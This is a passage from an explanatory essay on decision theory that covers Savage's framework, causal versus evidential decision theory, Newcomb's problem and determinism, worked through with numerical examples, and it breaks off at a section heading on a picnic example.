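# Causal information and what counts as an event in decision theory

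## Acts, states, events and outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she does not know what her choice will lead to. Under its best-known rule, she multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Before she can apply this rule, she has to divide her problem into things that have probabilities and things that have values. That division depends largely on her beliefs about what causes what. If she leaves them out, she may have to put a value on something that could not happen, such as a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg.

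The omelette example comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972, first published in 1954). Five good eggs are already in a bowl. A sixth lies unbroken beside it, and the cook must either use it now or waste it. She cannot tell from the shell whether it is rotten. She can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away unopened.

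| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| **Break it into a saucer** | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| **Throw it away** | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are *states*. A state describes everything relevant that the agent is uncertain about and does not control. Here the agent is uncertain only about one egg, so two short descriptions are enough.

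The cells are *outcomes*, which Savage calls consequences. An outcome is what happens to the agent, described in every respect that matters to its value. Savage allows this description to include money, health, the approval of friends, and even the will of God.

The rows are *acts*. In ordinary terms, an act is something the agent can choose to do. Savage formally defines it as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. "Break it into the bowl" is the function that gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined bowl if it is rotten. Under this definition, two options with the same outcome in every state count as one act. An act can also be a whole plan, as in the saucer row, where the cook tips the egg into the bowl if it looks good and discards it if it does not. If she also cared about what to eat after ruining the omelette, Savage would split the first row into two acts,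 one in which she then has toast and one in which she then goes to a restaurant.

Savage defines an *event* as a set of states. His example of a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, has 2¹², or 4,096, states. The event that exactly one egg is rotten contains 12 of them, and the event that at least one is rotten contains 4,095. Whether a description picks out a state or an event depends on how much of the world the model covers. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state if the model covers only that egg, but a set of 2,048 states if it covers the whole dozen. In the rival theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, acts, events and outcomes are all propositions, which can be true or false.

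### Putting numbers in the table

A *probability* measures how confident the agent is that a state is the actual one. It runs from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. In a finite table, the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its states. A *conditional probability* measures her confidence in one thing supposing that another is true. P(A given B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is not zero. Suppose that ten in every hundred eggs like this one are rotten, and that eight of the rotten eggs and two of the good ones float. The probability that the egg is rotten is then 0.1, but the probability that it is rotten given that it floats is 0.8.

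A *utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities carry information. Savage's formula combines the two measures. For an act f,

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states s, f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, u is its utility and P(s) is the probability of the state. The result is the expected utility of the act.

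Suppose the cook thinks the egg has a 0.9 chance of being good. She values the six-egg omelette at 100, a five-egg omelette at 80, and the ruined bowl at 0. She subtracts 5 for washing a saucer and 10 for throwing away a good egg.

| Act | Utility if good | Utility if rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 100 | 0 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 |
| Break it into a saucer | 95 | 75 | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93 |
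| Throw it away | 70 | 80 | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 71 |

She should use the saucer. With the same utilities, the bowl is better if she thinks the probability that the egg is good is above 15/16, or about 0.94, because the near-certain nuisance of washing up then outweighs the small chance of losing everything. Throwing the egg away is best only if she puts that probability below 1/6.

### Why three acts are not enough

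These numbers are invented, and a real cook might struggle to supply better ones. Savage proposed to infer her probabilities from her preferences among acts instead of asking her for them, because he thought that a state of mind that showed itself in no behaviour other than answers to questions was irrelevant to a theory of decision.

A *representation theorem* supports this. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, it shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then there is a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. One of the axioms, for instance, is that if she likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, then she likes x at least as much as z. Savage proved that preferences obeying his axioms fix the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to the choice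 of zero and unit. How much this shows depends on what one takes a utility to be. Some theorists regard it as a real quantity in the mind, such as the strength of a desire, which preferences reveal. For others, including Savage on Thoma's reading, a utility is only a convenient summary of preferences, so an agent has no utilities for things she has no preferences about.

Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that the cook's ranking of her three acts is far too little information to determine her probabilities and utilities. Suppose she likes the saucer best, the bowl next and the bin least. An observer who knew this ranking and all the utilities above could conclude only that she puts the probability of a good egg between about 0.73 and 0.94. If he had to work out the utilities as well, the range would be wider.

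To narrow down the probability a person assigns to an egg being good, an observer needs her preferences about acts that nobody has offered her. He can ask whether she would rather win a prize if the egg is good or if it is rotten. If she chooses the first bet, she thinks a good egg is more likely. To get an exact figure, he can compare the bet on a good egg with a random draw from a hundred numbered tickets. If she is indifferent between winning the prize if the egg is good and winning it if one of ninety specified tickets is drawn, her probability is 0.9.

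He finds her utilities in much the same way. To place "five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash" between the ruined bowl at 0 and the six-egg omelette at 100, he looks for the number of winning tickets at which she is indifferent between that outcome and a draw between the two extremes. If the number is seventy-five, the utility is 75. Savage's own proof is more complicated, but it relies on comparisons of this type.

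But a winning ticket in the draw has to yield a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten, and no cook can arrange that. Savage's theorem involves many such acts because, in its standard form, it requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. The philosopher John Broome named this requirement the *rectangular field assumption*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Two states and six outcomes give thirty-six functions, and the cook can perform only the three in the table. The other thirty-three include the *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. One of these would involve making a six-egg omelette with a rotten egg, which Gaifman and Liu call a "miraculous" production. Savage cannot easily drop the constant acts, because he defines a preference for one outcome over another as a preference between the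 two corresponding constant acts.

### Two meanings of "event"

In everyday speech an event is something that happens, such as a wedding, an explosion or the breaking of an egg. Philosophers of causation use the word in roughly this way, because they usually take causes and effects to be happenings. Savage's events, by contrast, are sets of states. He says that they are timeless, and that one should not speak of Lincoln's assassination as an event that occurred in 1865. For him, "Lincoln's assassination in 1865" is an event that *obtains*, which means only that the true state is a member of the set.

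Savage's events are closer to what metaphysicians call facts than to what they call events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) illustrates the difference with Caesar's death, which took place in Rome in 44 BCE, whereas *that Caesar died* is a fact everywhere and at all times. "The sixth egg is rotten" is an event for Savage, although nothing need be happening to the egg while the cook looks at it. "Exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten" is also an event, although it can be true in twelve different ways that have no single happening in common. Lewis (1986), in *Events*, warned that the events which suit a theory of meaning may well not be the events that are causes and effects. The same may be true of the events that suit a theory of choice.

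The best-known criterion for event identity is Donald Davidson's 1969 proposal that events are identical exactly when they share all their causes and effects. By this criterion, Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar are one event under two descriptions, while a metal ball's spinning and its simultaneous heating are two events. W. V. O. Quine, among others, objected that the criterion is circular. If causes and effects are themselves events, we can't check whether two events share them without already knowing when events are identical. Davidson abandoned the criterion in 1985 and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, then joined Quine in identifying events by their location in space and time.

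This difficulty does not arise for Savage's events. They are sets of states, so two events are identical when they contain the same states, regardless of causation. But the causal question still arises in choosing the states.

### Where causal beliefs enter

*Causal information* here means the agent's beliefs about what depends on what, including what her acts can and cannot influence. The beliefs must be her own because the model describes her decision, a point the philosopher Jason Konek makes about whether states are independent of acts.

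Savage's table already contains a good deal of causal information. The entry "no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed" is correct only if one rotten egg spoils the whole bowl. For a cook who is unsure of this, Savage doubled the number of states, so that each state specifies both whether the egg is rotten and whether one rotten egg ruins an omelette. Her doubt about an effect then becomes doubt about which state is actual, and Savage thought it obvious that the same method would work in general. Bradley (2015) objects in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that the standard framework confines uncertainty to the state of the world, and so leaves out uncertainty about what our interventions will do. Savage's method can represent the cook's doubt, but only after someone has noticed the causal question and included its possible answers in the states.

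Causal information affects three steps in constructing a decision problem: choosing the states, describing the outcomes, and deciding which combinations of states and outcomes to allow.

The states in the omelette problem work well because the egg was good or rotten before the cook picked it up, and her act cannot change that. If she had instead labelled the columns "breakfast turns out well" and "breakfast turns out badly", there would be no single P(s) to put into Savage's formula, because the chance of a good breakfast depends on whether she uses the bowl or the saucer. She needs to know what her act influences to tell which pair of columns can serve as states.

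With outcomes, the difficulty is deciding how much of their history to include. If the cook throws the egg away, she eats the same five-egg omelette in either state, but Savage lists two different outcomes because in one of them she has destroyed a good egg. That effect of her act belongs in the outcome if she minds the waste, and her utilities above indicate that she does.

Once the outcome includes the clause, however, it is no longer possible in every state. Nobody can destroy a good sixth egg if the sixth egg is rotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory calls this an internal tension in Savage's framework: the more detailed the outcomes are, the more of the required functions are nonsense. Other combinations contain no contradiction but still seem wrong. A forum post, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, gives the example of an agent who uses a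 coin flip to control whether there is a nuclear attack. An attack could follow heads and peace could follow tails, but the agent rules out, on causal grounds alone, that anything she can do would make one depend on the other.

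## Choosing states that the act does not influence

The student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same mistake as a cook who divides her states into good and bad breakfasts. The student is wondering whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she decides not to study.

Suppose that passing is worth 100 to her and that studying costs her 10.

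| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 90 | −10 |
| **Do not study** | 100 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 10 in both columns, so it *dominates* studying, which means that it has the better outcome in every state. Suppose that she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.3 chance if she does not. Studying then has the higher expected utility, at 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, compared with 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 for not studying. A rule against choosing dominated acts would still rule out studying, even though the rule seems safe because it does not depend on any probabilities.

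The numbers in the table are correct, but the choice of columns is wrong. When she compares 90 with 100, she supposes that she will pass whether or not she studies, and when she compares −10 with 0, she supposes that she will fail either way. She never considers the possibility that she will pass if she studies and fail if she doesn't.

### Dependency hypotheses

The student can repair the table by making each state a claim about how her result depends on her studying. She needs three such states. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis called a state of this kind a *dependency hypothesis*, meaning a complete account of what the agent's present acts would and would not bring about among the things she cares about.

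| | Pass either way (probability 0.3) | Pass only if she studies (0.6) | Fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| **Do not study** | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With these states, studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 90 + 0.6 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 30. The totals are the same as before, but they now come from Savage's formula, with one probability for each state. The dominance argument no longer applies, because studying is better by 90 in the middle column. If she were sure that the middle column's state was false, perhaps because the examiner had drawn the results by lot, the argument would be sound and she should not study.

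There is a fourth possibility, that she would pass only if she did not study, since studying might keep her up so late that she slept through the exam. The table gives this a probability of zero, but other values are consistent with the two chances of passing. If its probability is q, then "pass either way" has probability 0.3 − q, "pass only if she studies" has 0.6 + q, and "fail either way" has 0.1 − q, so q can be anything from 0 to 0.1. The expected utilities are 80 and 30 whatever q is. She would need to know q only if she also cared about what would have happened had she chosen differently, for instance if she would hate to have studied for an exam she would have passed anyway.

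In this kind of table, each state lists the outcome of every act. We can construct the states by writing down every way of assigning a possible outcome to each act. Two acts and two possible outcomes give 2², or four, states. This reverses Savage's definition of an act as a function from states to outcomes, since each state is now a function from acts to outcomes. The economist Burkhard Schipper uses the same state space to study which states and outcomes can occur together.

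Savage's omelette table already has this form. The state "the sixth egg is good" is short for a list of what each act would produce: a six-egg omelette if the cook breaks the egg into the bowl, a six-egg omelette and a dirty saucer if she breaks it into the saucer, and a five-egg omelette and a wasted egg if she throws it away. Three acts and six outcomes give 216 such lists. The cook can ignore 214 of them because of what she believes about eggs and bowls.

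The student's act does not influence which list is true. If she would pass by studying and fail otherwise, that is so whether or not she studies. She influences only which entry on the list comes about.

### Putting causation into the probabilities or into the states

Lewis's proposal was one of several. In a letter to him in 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested leaving the states alone and changing the probabilities. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out this idea and published it in 1978. Write A > S for the counterfactual "if the agent were to do A, then S would be the case". The utility of an act is then

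U(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A & S),

where the sum runs over the states S. With this formula the student can keep her columns "pass" and "fail". The probability that she would pass if she studied is 0.9, because she would do so under "pass either way" and under "pass only if she studies".

It would be simpler to use the conditional probability of S given A. This gives *evidential decision theory*, in which the value of an act is

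V(A) = Σ P(S given A) · u(A & S).

The two formulas agree for the student, but they can disagree in other cases because one thing can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does not influence the second. Gibbard and Harper took V to measure how welcome the news of an act would be, and U to measure how well the act would promote the agent's goals.

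In a standard imaginary example, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, so learning that one is about to smoke is bad news, but giving up would not help. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, uses the case to distinguish conditioning on an act from intervening to bring it about. An intervention cuts the act off from its usual causes, including the gene, so it does not change the probability of cancer. Sophisticated evidential theorists reply that smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often among people who have the gene, and also among people who lack it. An evidential theorist who calculates separately for people with and without the gene will therefore smoke if she enjoys it. Vassend comments that she is then, in effect, using causal information to decide what to condition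 on.

The formula that Gibbard and Harper used assumes that there is a fact about what would happen if the agent did A. This is doubtful for chancy processes. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads. Brian Skyrms avoided the problem in 1980 by separating the factors that the agent cannot influence, K, from those that she can, C:

U(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C given K & A) · u(C & K & A).

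The outer sum runs over the K's and the inner one over the C's. Suppose the exam paper is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the student is certain to pass if she studies and has a 0.5 chance if she doesn't. If it is hard, her chances are 0.8 and 0.1. With an easy paper, studying is worth 90 and not studying is worth 50. With a hard one, studying is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70 and not studying is worth 10. Averaging over the two papers again gives 80 for studying and 30 for not studying.

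Lewis's formula is shorter:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K & A),

where the K's are now dependency hypotheses. Where chance is involved, he let each hypothesis specify the chances of the various outcomes under each act. His formula matches Skyrms's if the value of each cell is itself an average over the things the agent can influence. All these theories count as *causal decision theory*, and they lead to the same choices when their background assumptions hold. But they assign different work to the states. Gibbard and Harper express the agent's causal beliefs in the probabilities of counterfactuals, so almost any states will do. Skyrms and Lewis express them in the states, and can then use ordinary probabilities.

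### The sure-thing principle

The student's bad argument resembles one that Savage thought hardly anyone would reject. A businessman is considering buying property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting to find out, and called the principle behind this reasoning the *sure-thing principle*. Similarly, the student would rather not study if she knew she would pass, or if she knew she would fail. The two cases differ because studying can affect whether she passes, while nobody expects the purchase to affect the election.

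In 1972 the statistician Colin Blyth raised the problem in connection with Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better in every subgroup but worse overall. Invented figures for two medical treatments show how this can happen.

| | Severe cases who recovered | Mild cases who recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New treatment** | 27 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 36 of 100 |
| **Old treatment** | 2 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 74 of 100 |

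A gambler may choose either row. Someone then draws a patient at random from that row, and the gambler wins if the patient recovered. If he knew that the patient would be a severe case, he would choose the new treatment, because its recovery rate for severe cases is 30 per cent and the old treatment's is 20. He would also choose it if he knew that the patient would be a mild case, because the rates are then 90 and 80 per cent. Yet he should choose the old treatment, because it gives him a 74 per cent chance of winning and the new one gives him only 36. Blyth concluded that Savage's principle does not apply to options that involve a sequence of operations, such as choosing a row and then drawing a patient from it.

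The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced this restriction with a causal one. An act that raises the probability of a good result in every subgroup also raises it overall, as long as the act does not change the proportions of the subgroups. The gambler's choice does change them, because a case is severe with probability 0.9 if he picks the new treatment and 0.1 if he picks the old one. But when a doctor treats a single patient, her prescription cannot change how ill he was when he came in. If the differences within the subgroups are caused by the treatments, she should prescribe the new one, even though the old one had better results overall.

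Pearl's condition explains why these examples do not refute Savage's formal axiom. In Savage's theory no act can make an event more likely, so the axiom is safe to apply once we have states that the acts do not influence, but it cannot be used to find those states.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which evidential and causal considerations favour different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

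| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If dollars measure utility and we use conditional probabilities, taking one box has a much higher value than taking both. The value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. The value of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

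The causal theorist starts from the fact that the agent cannot affect what the predictor did yesterday. The two columns are dependency hypotheses, and the probability of each does not depend on which act she chooses. If p is her probability that the million is there, taking one box has a utility of 1,000,000p and taking both has a utility of 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both yields 1,000 more in each state, so its utility is 1,000 higher whatever p is.

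Savage's own formula gives the opposite result if the states are chosen differently. Suppose the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever option she considers. Taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. Taking both pays $1,000 if he is right and $1,001,000 if he is wrong. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, calculated without conditional probabilities. But she influences whether he is right. If the million is in the box, he is right if she takes only the opaque box and wrong if she takes both. These states have the same defect as "pass" and "fail", although it is harder to see because their probabilities stay the same.

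One-boxers object that they leave richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has arranged to reward people for being irrational. They add that, before he makes his prediction, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still a mistake. Ellery Eells argued that evidential theorists can take both boxes too. If the agent's beliefs and desires caused both the prediction and her choice, and she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

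### When the predictor cannot be wrong

Suppose the agent is certain that the prediction is correct. Two of the four cells then have probability zero: the one where she takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, and the one where she takes both boxes and gets the million. The causal argument uses both cells, since it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and $1,000 with $0. A causal theorist therefore needs to justify counting the $1,001,000 and the $0, which the agent is certain not to get.

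The formula can still be applied, since it multiplies the utility of each cell by the probability of the state, and both states have positive probabilities as long as the agent has not made up her mind. The cells are also easy to describe. If the million is in the opaque box, a person who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. The agent is certain that nobody will do this because she trusts the predictor, although nothing about the boxes or the money prevents it. A six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg cannot be described so straightforwardly.

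Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defends the use of such cells with a simpler case. An agent may take the left box or the right box. Both contain $100 if a predictor expected her to go left, and both contain $10 if he expected her to go right. She is certain that the predictor was correct. If we use conditional probabilities, the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10, so an evidential theorist would pay up to $90 to take the left one. Gallow asks us to imagine a friend who can see into the boxes. Whatever the friend sees, the boxes contain the same amount, so paying to take the left one wastes money. Gallow thinks the left box looks better because the agent can control her beliefs about the money and mistakes this for control over the money.

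The evidential theorist can reply that the friend has information that the agent lacks. Given what the agent knows, she will leave with $1,000 if she takes both of Newcomb's boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one. The $1,001,000 gets a weight of zero because she is certain that she will not receive it, and it is strange to recommend taking both boxes for the sake of such a sum. The causal theorist agrees that two-boxers are certain to leave with less, but denies that taking the second box makes them poorer. I can see no way to settle the matter from the table alone, because the two sides disagree about what the zero should multiply.

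Some people take both boxes when the predictor is 99 per cent reliable but only one when he is infallible. Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that this is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. As Sandgren and Williamson (2020) explain his argument in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, any fallible predictor is equivalent to a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong, so someone who takes one box from an infallible predictor should usually take one from a fallible predictor too. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "certainly right" and "certainly wrong" are not dependency hypotheses, and that the causal theorist should not use them as states.

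### Information from the future

Newcomb's predictor acts before the agent does, but happening before the act is not enough to make something a suitable state. Gallow considers agents with *foreknowledge*, which he defines as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and comes from the future events themselves. A person would have foreknowledge if she learned from a time traveller what was going to happen. Lewis thought such cases were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem.

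In one of Gallow's examples, an agent and her sister each have a wrapped gift. One gift contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent can put a sticker on either gift, which makes no difference to who opens which. An oracle who can see the future tells her that the gift she puts the sticker on will be the one with the toy. If she conditions on this, she should put the sticker on her own gift, because doing so would be excellent news.

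But the gifts are already packed. If the states are "the toy is in her gift" and "the toy is in her sister's gift", the sticker changes nothing in either state, and the two placements have the same utility. The oracle's message implies that the sticker will not go on the coal, so two cells have a probability of zero. Gallow still counts those cells, because he holds the contents of the gifts fixed and asks what would follow if she moved the sticker. It would then be on the coal, and the message would have been different if the oracle still spoke truly. Although the message came before the act, the act is one of its causes, so the agent can use the contents of the gifts as states but not the message.

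### Determinism and excluded acts

A state *excludes* an act if the agent cannot perform the act when that state is actual. A state could in principle describe the entire past and the laws of nature. If those laws are deterministic, the state excludes every act but one, because the past and the laws together settle what the agent will do.

For most decisions she can leave this information out. To decide whether to take an umbrella, for example, she needs only the states "rain" and "no rain", not "rain, and the laws determine that she takes the umbrella". But Ahmed found a way to make the information matter, by offering a bet on it.

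In the draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now take Bet 2. Suzie believes in determinism, and she believes that she is free, at least in the sense that decision theory should be able to advise her.

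| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, then P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, then P is false and she loses $1. She knows all this beforehand. But she cannot influence what happened 10 million years before Christ, and Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. Causal decision theorists therefore seem to have to recommend a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. Their argument depends entirely on the $10 gain and the $10 loss, which are the outcomes of excluded acts.

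Some causal theorists answer that Suzie has no decision to make. In James Joyce's version of this reply, when each state settles the act, an agent who "deliberates" is only trying to find out what she will do. The umbrella case remains a real decision because its states do not settle the act. Sandgren and Williamson object that people in Suzie's position can still need different advice. They imagine a bet on three deterministic hypotheses. Under one, the agent is determined to take the first option and lose $100. Under another, she is determined to take it and win $200. Under the third, she takes the second option and wins $100. Someone nearly certain that she will lose $100 if she takes the first option should avoid it, and someone nearly certain that she will win $200 if she takes it should take it. Telling both of them that they have nothing to decide seems inadequate.

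#### What to hold fixed

Another response is to reconsider the counterfactuals. The act could not have been different while the past and the laws both stayed the same. Lewis kept the past the same until shortly before the act and then allowed a small violation of the actual laws, such as the firing of a neuron that did not fire. The philosopher Cian Dorr keeps the laws the same and lets the past differ, typically in microscopic ways, back to the beginning of the universe.

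*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) shows that each approach has a problem. An agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic and never violated is offered two bets. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no violation and nothing if there is. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no violation and $11 if there is. She should take *a*. But on Lewis's account, if she is going to take *a* and win $10, she would have won $11 with *b*, because the laws would have been violated. If she is going to take *b* and win $1, she would have won nothing with *a*, for the same reason. So on Lewis's account *b* is the better bet whichever she takes.

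Dorr avoids this result but faces the same problem if the bet is on how the universe began. Suppose the agent is certain of the initial conditions. Bet *a* pays $10 if she is right about them and nothing if she is wrong, while *b* pays $1 if she is right and $11 if she is wrong. Dorr has to say that the universe would have begun differently if the agent had bet differently, so *b* again ranks above *a*.

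Gallow's own rule is to hold fixed whatever the act does not causally influence. This includes the laws and the initial conditions, but he considers them one at a time. He uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations for how some variables influence others, and he accepts a model only if its variables can vary independently. Her bet can vary independently of whether the laws are violated, and independently of the initial conditions, but not of both together, so no correct model contains all three variables. Gallow can therefore say that if she had bet differently, the laws would still have held. He can also say that the universe would still have begun in the same way, but he does not have to say that both would have been true together.

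To do this, he gives up the principle, included in most theories of counterfactuals, that if two things would have been true, then anything that follows from them would also have been true. There is some independent reason to doubt the principle here. As *Decision-making under determinism* points out, facts outside an agent's control may have consequences that are within her control. The past and the laws are both outside Suzie's control, but together they entail which bet she takes.

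The three approaches lead to different bets. The last column applies each of them to Suzie.

| | Held fixed | Bet on the laws | Bet on the initial conditions | Suzie's bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lewis** | the past, until just before the act | *b* | *a* | Bet 1 |
| **Dorr** | the laws | *a* | *b* | Bet 2 |
| **Gallow** | the laws and the initial conditions, one at a time | *a* | *a* | Bet 1 |

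Gallow gets the intuitive answer to both of his own bets, but his approach does not seem to help Suzie. Ahmed worded P so that its truth depends only on the state of the world in 10 million BC. If Gallow holds that state fixed, Bet 1 is still $9 better whether P is true or false. He could accept this and blame the opposite intuition on the illusion of control that he found in the case of the left and right boxes. That explanation seems less believable to me here, because Suzie is taking a bet that she knows she will lose, not just getting bad news about something she can't change.

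#### Removing the impossible cells

Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's dependency hypotheses but do not count every combination of act and state. They hold fixed the actual laws and the past that each state describes, and give no weight to an outcome if the agent is certain that reaching it would violate those laws. For each act, the agent sets aside the states that exclude it, rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. If every state excludes an act, she may not choose it.

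In Suzie's case, the removed cells are "P is true" for Bet 1 and "P is false" for Bet 2. Bet 1 is then worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1, so she should take Bet 2. Giving P a probability of zero would not produce this result, because it would remove the whole "P is true" column, including the cell for Bet 2, which has to stay.

Another of their examples shows what happens when a state excludes one act but leaves a choice between others.

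| | State P, which excludes A₁ | State Q, which excludes A₂ | State R, which excludes A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A₁** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **A₂** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **A₃** | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the ordinary causal formula, an agent who is nearly certain of P should choose A₁ for the 100, even though A₁ pays 100 only in the state that prevents her from choosing it. If she removes the excluded cells, A₁ is worth 0 and A₂ and A₃ are each worth 10, so she may choose either A₂ or A₃. It is also hard to claim that she has no decision to make, since two acts are open to her in every state.

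The obvious objection is that this method amounts to evidential decision theory, since it gives Bets 1 and 2 exactly the values they would get from conditional probabilities. Sandgren and Williamson reply that they remove a cell because it is futile to aim at it, not because the act would be evidence against the state. The two methods therefore differ in Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent reliable predictor, where no cell requires a violation of the laws and Sandgren and Williamson take both boxes. But where every state settles the act, as in Suzie's case, the two methods must give the same values, because the states that do not exclude Bet 1 are the states in which she takes it.

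Boris Kment makes a related proposal in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*. He evaluates an option by how likely a good outcome is in possible situations where the agent takes that option and everything her decision does not affect is as it actually is. While evaluating the option, she should assume that there are such situations. Suzie can therefore consider Bet 1 only on the assumption that the past and the laws allow her to take it, in which case she loses $1.

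Real agents are rarely certain about the laws of nature. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent confident that P, if true, determines that she takes Bet 2, and equally confident that P, if false, determines that she takes Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson describe several standards for removing cells. If she removes a cell only when she is certain that it would violate the laws, she keeps all four and takes Bet 1. If 98 per cent confidence is enough, she removes two and takes Bet 2. She might instead remove the cells that she *knows* would violate the laws, and then which bet she takes depends on how good her evidence is. Sandgren and Williamson do not choose between these standards, and say that they have no firm intuitions about the case.

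## Describing outcomes: how much of their history to include

Once the cook has a set of states that her act does not influence, she has to decide how fully to describe the outcome in each cell of the table. Savage's theory restricts this choice with an axiom of *state neutrality*. The axiom requires an agent to rank any two outcomes the same way whichever state is actual, except for states the agent is certain are not actual.

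The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. She prefers lemonade on a hot day and cocoa on a cold one, and she thinks the probability of hot weather is 0.4.

| | Hot (0.4) | Cold (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lemonade** | 10 | 3 |
| **Cocoa** | 2 | 6 |

If the outcomes are simply "lemonade" and "cocoa", her ranking of them depends on the weather, so she violates state neutrality. Her tastes are reasonable, but the outcomes are too vague.

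This would mislead an observer who was trying to infer her probabilities from her choices. She would buy lemonade rather than cocoa, since their expected utilities are 5.8 and 4.4, so he concludes that lemonade is the better prize. He then offers her a choice of lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold, or the reverse. She chooses the first. By Savage's method, he infers that she thinks hot weather is more likely, because she staked the better prize on it. In fact she thinks cold weather is more likely, and she chose the first option only because it gives her the right drink in either weather.

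Vague descriptions of outcomes can also lead the agent herself to choose wrongly. Suppose a shop lets her wait and buy whichever drink suits the weather. If she values "lemonade" at its average of 5.8 and "cocoa" at 4.4, waiting seems to be worth 0.4 × 5.8 + 0.6 × 4.4 = 4.96, which is less than buying lemonade now. Waiting is really worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, because she would buy each drink only in the weather that suits it. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) warn in *Counterfactual Desirability* that an agent who maximises expected utility under a coarse description of outcomes may not do so under a full one.

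The remedy is to include the weather in the outcomes. "Lemonade in hot weather" is then worth 10 and "lemonade in cold weather" 3, whichever state is actual. Savage's axioms do not always require such detailed outcomes. They imply infinitely many states but allow as few as two outcomes, as Dietrich (2016) notes in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*. For someone who cared only about winning, "win" and "lose" would be enough.

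### The picnic

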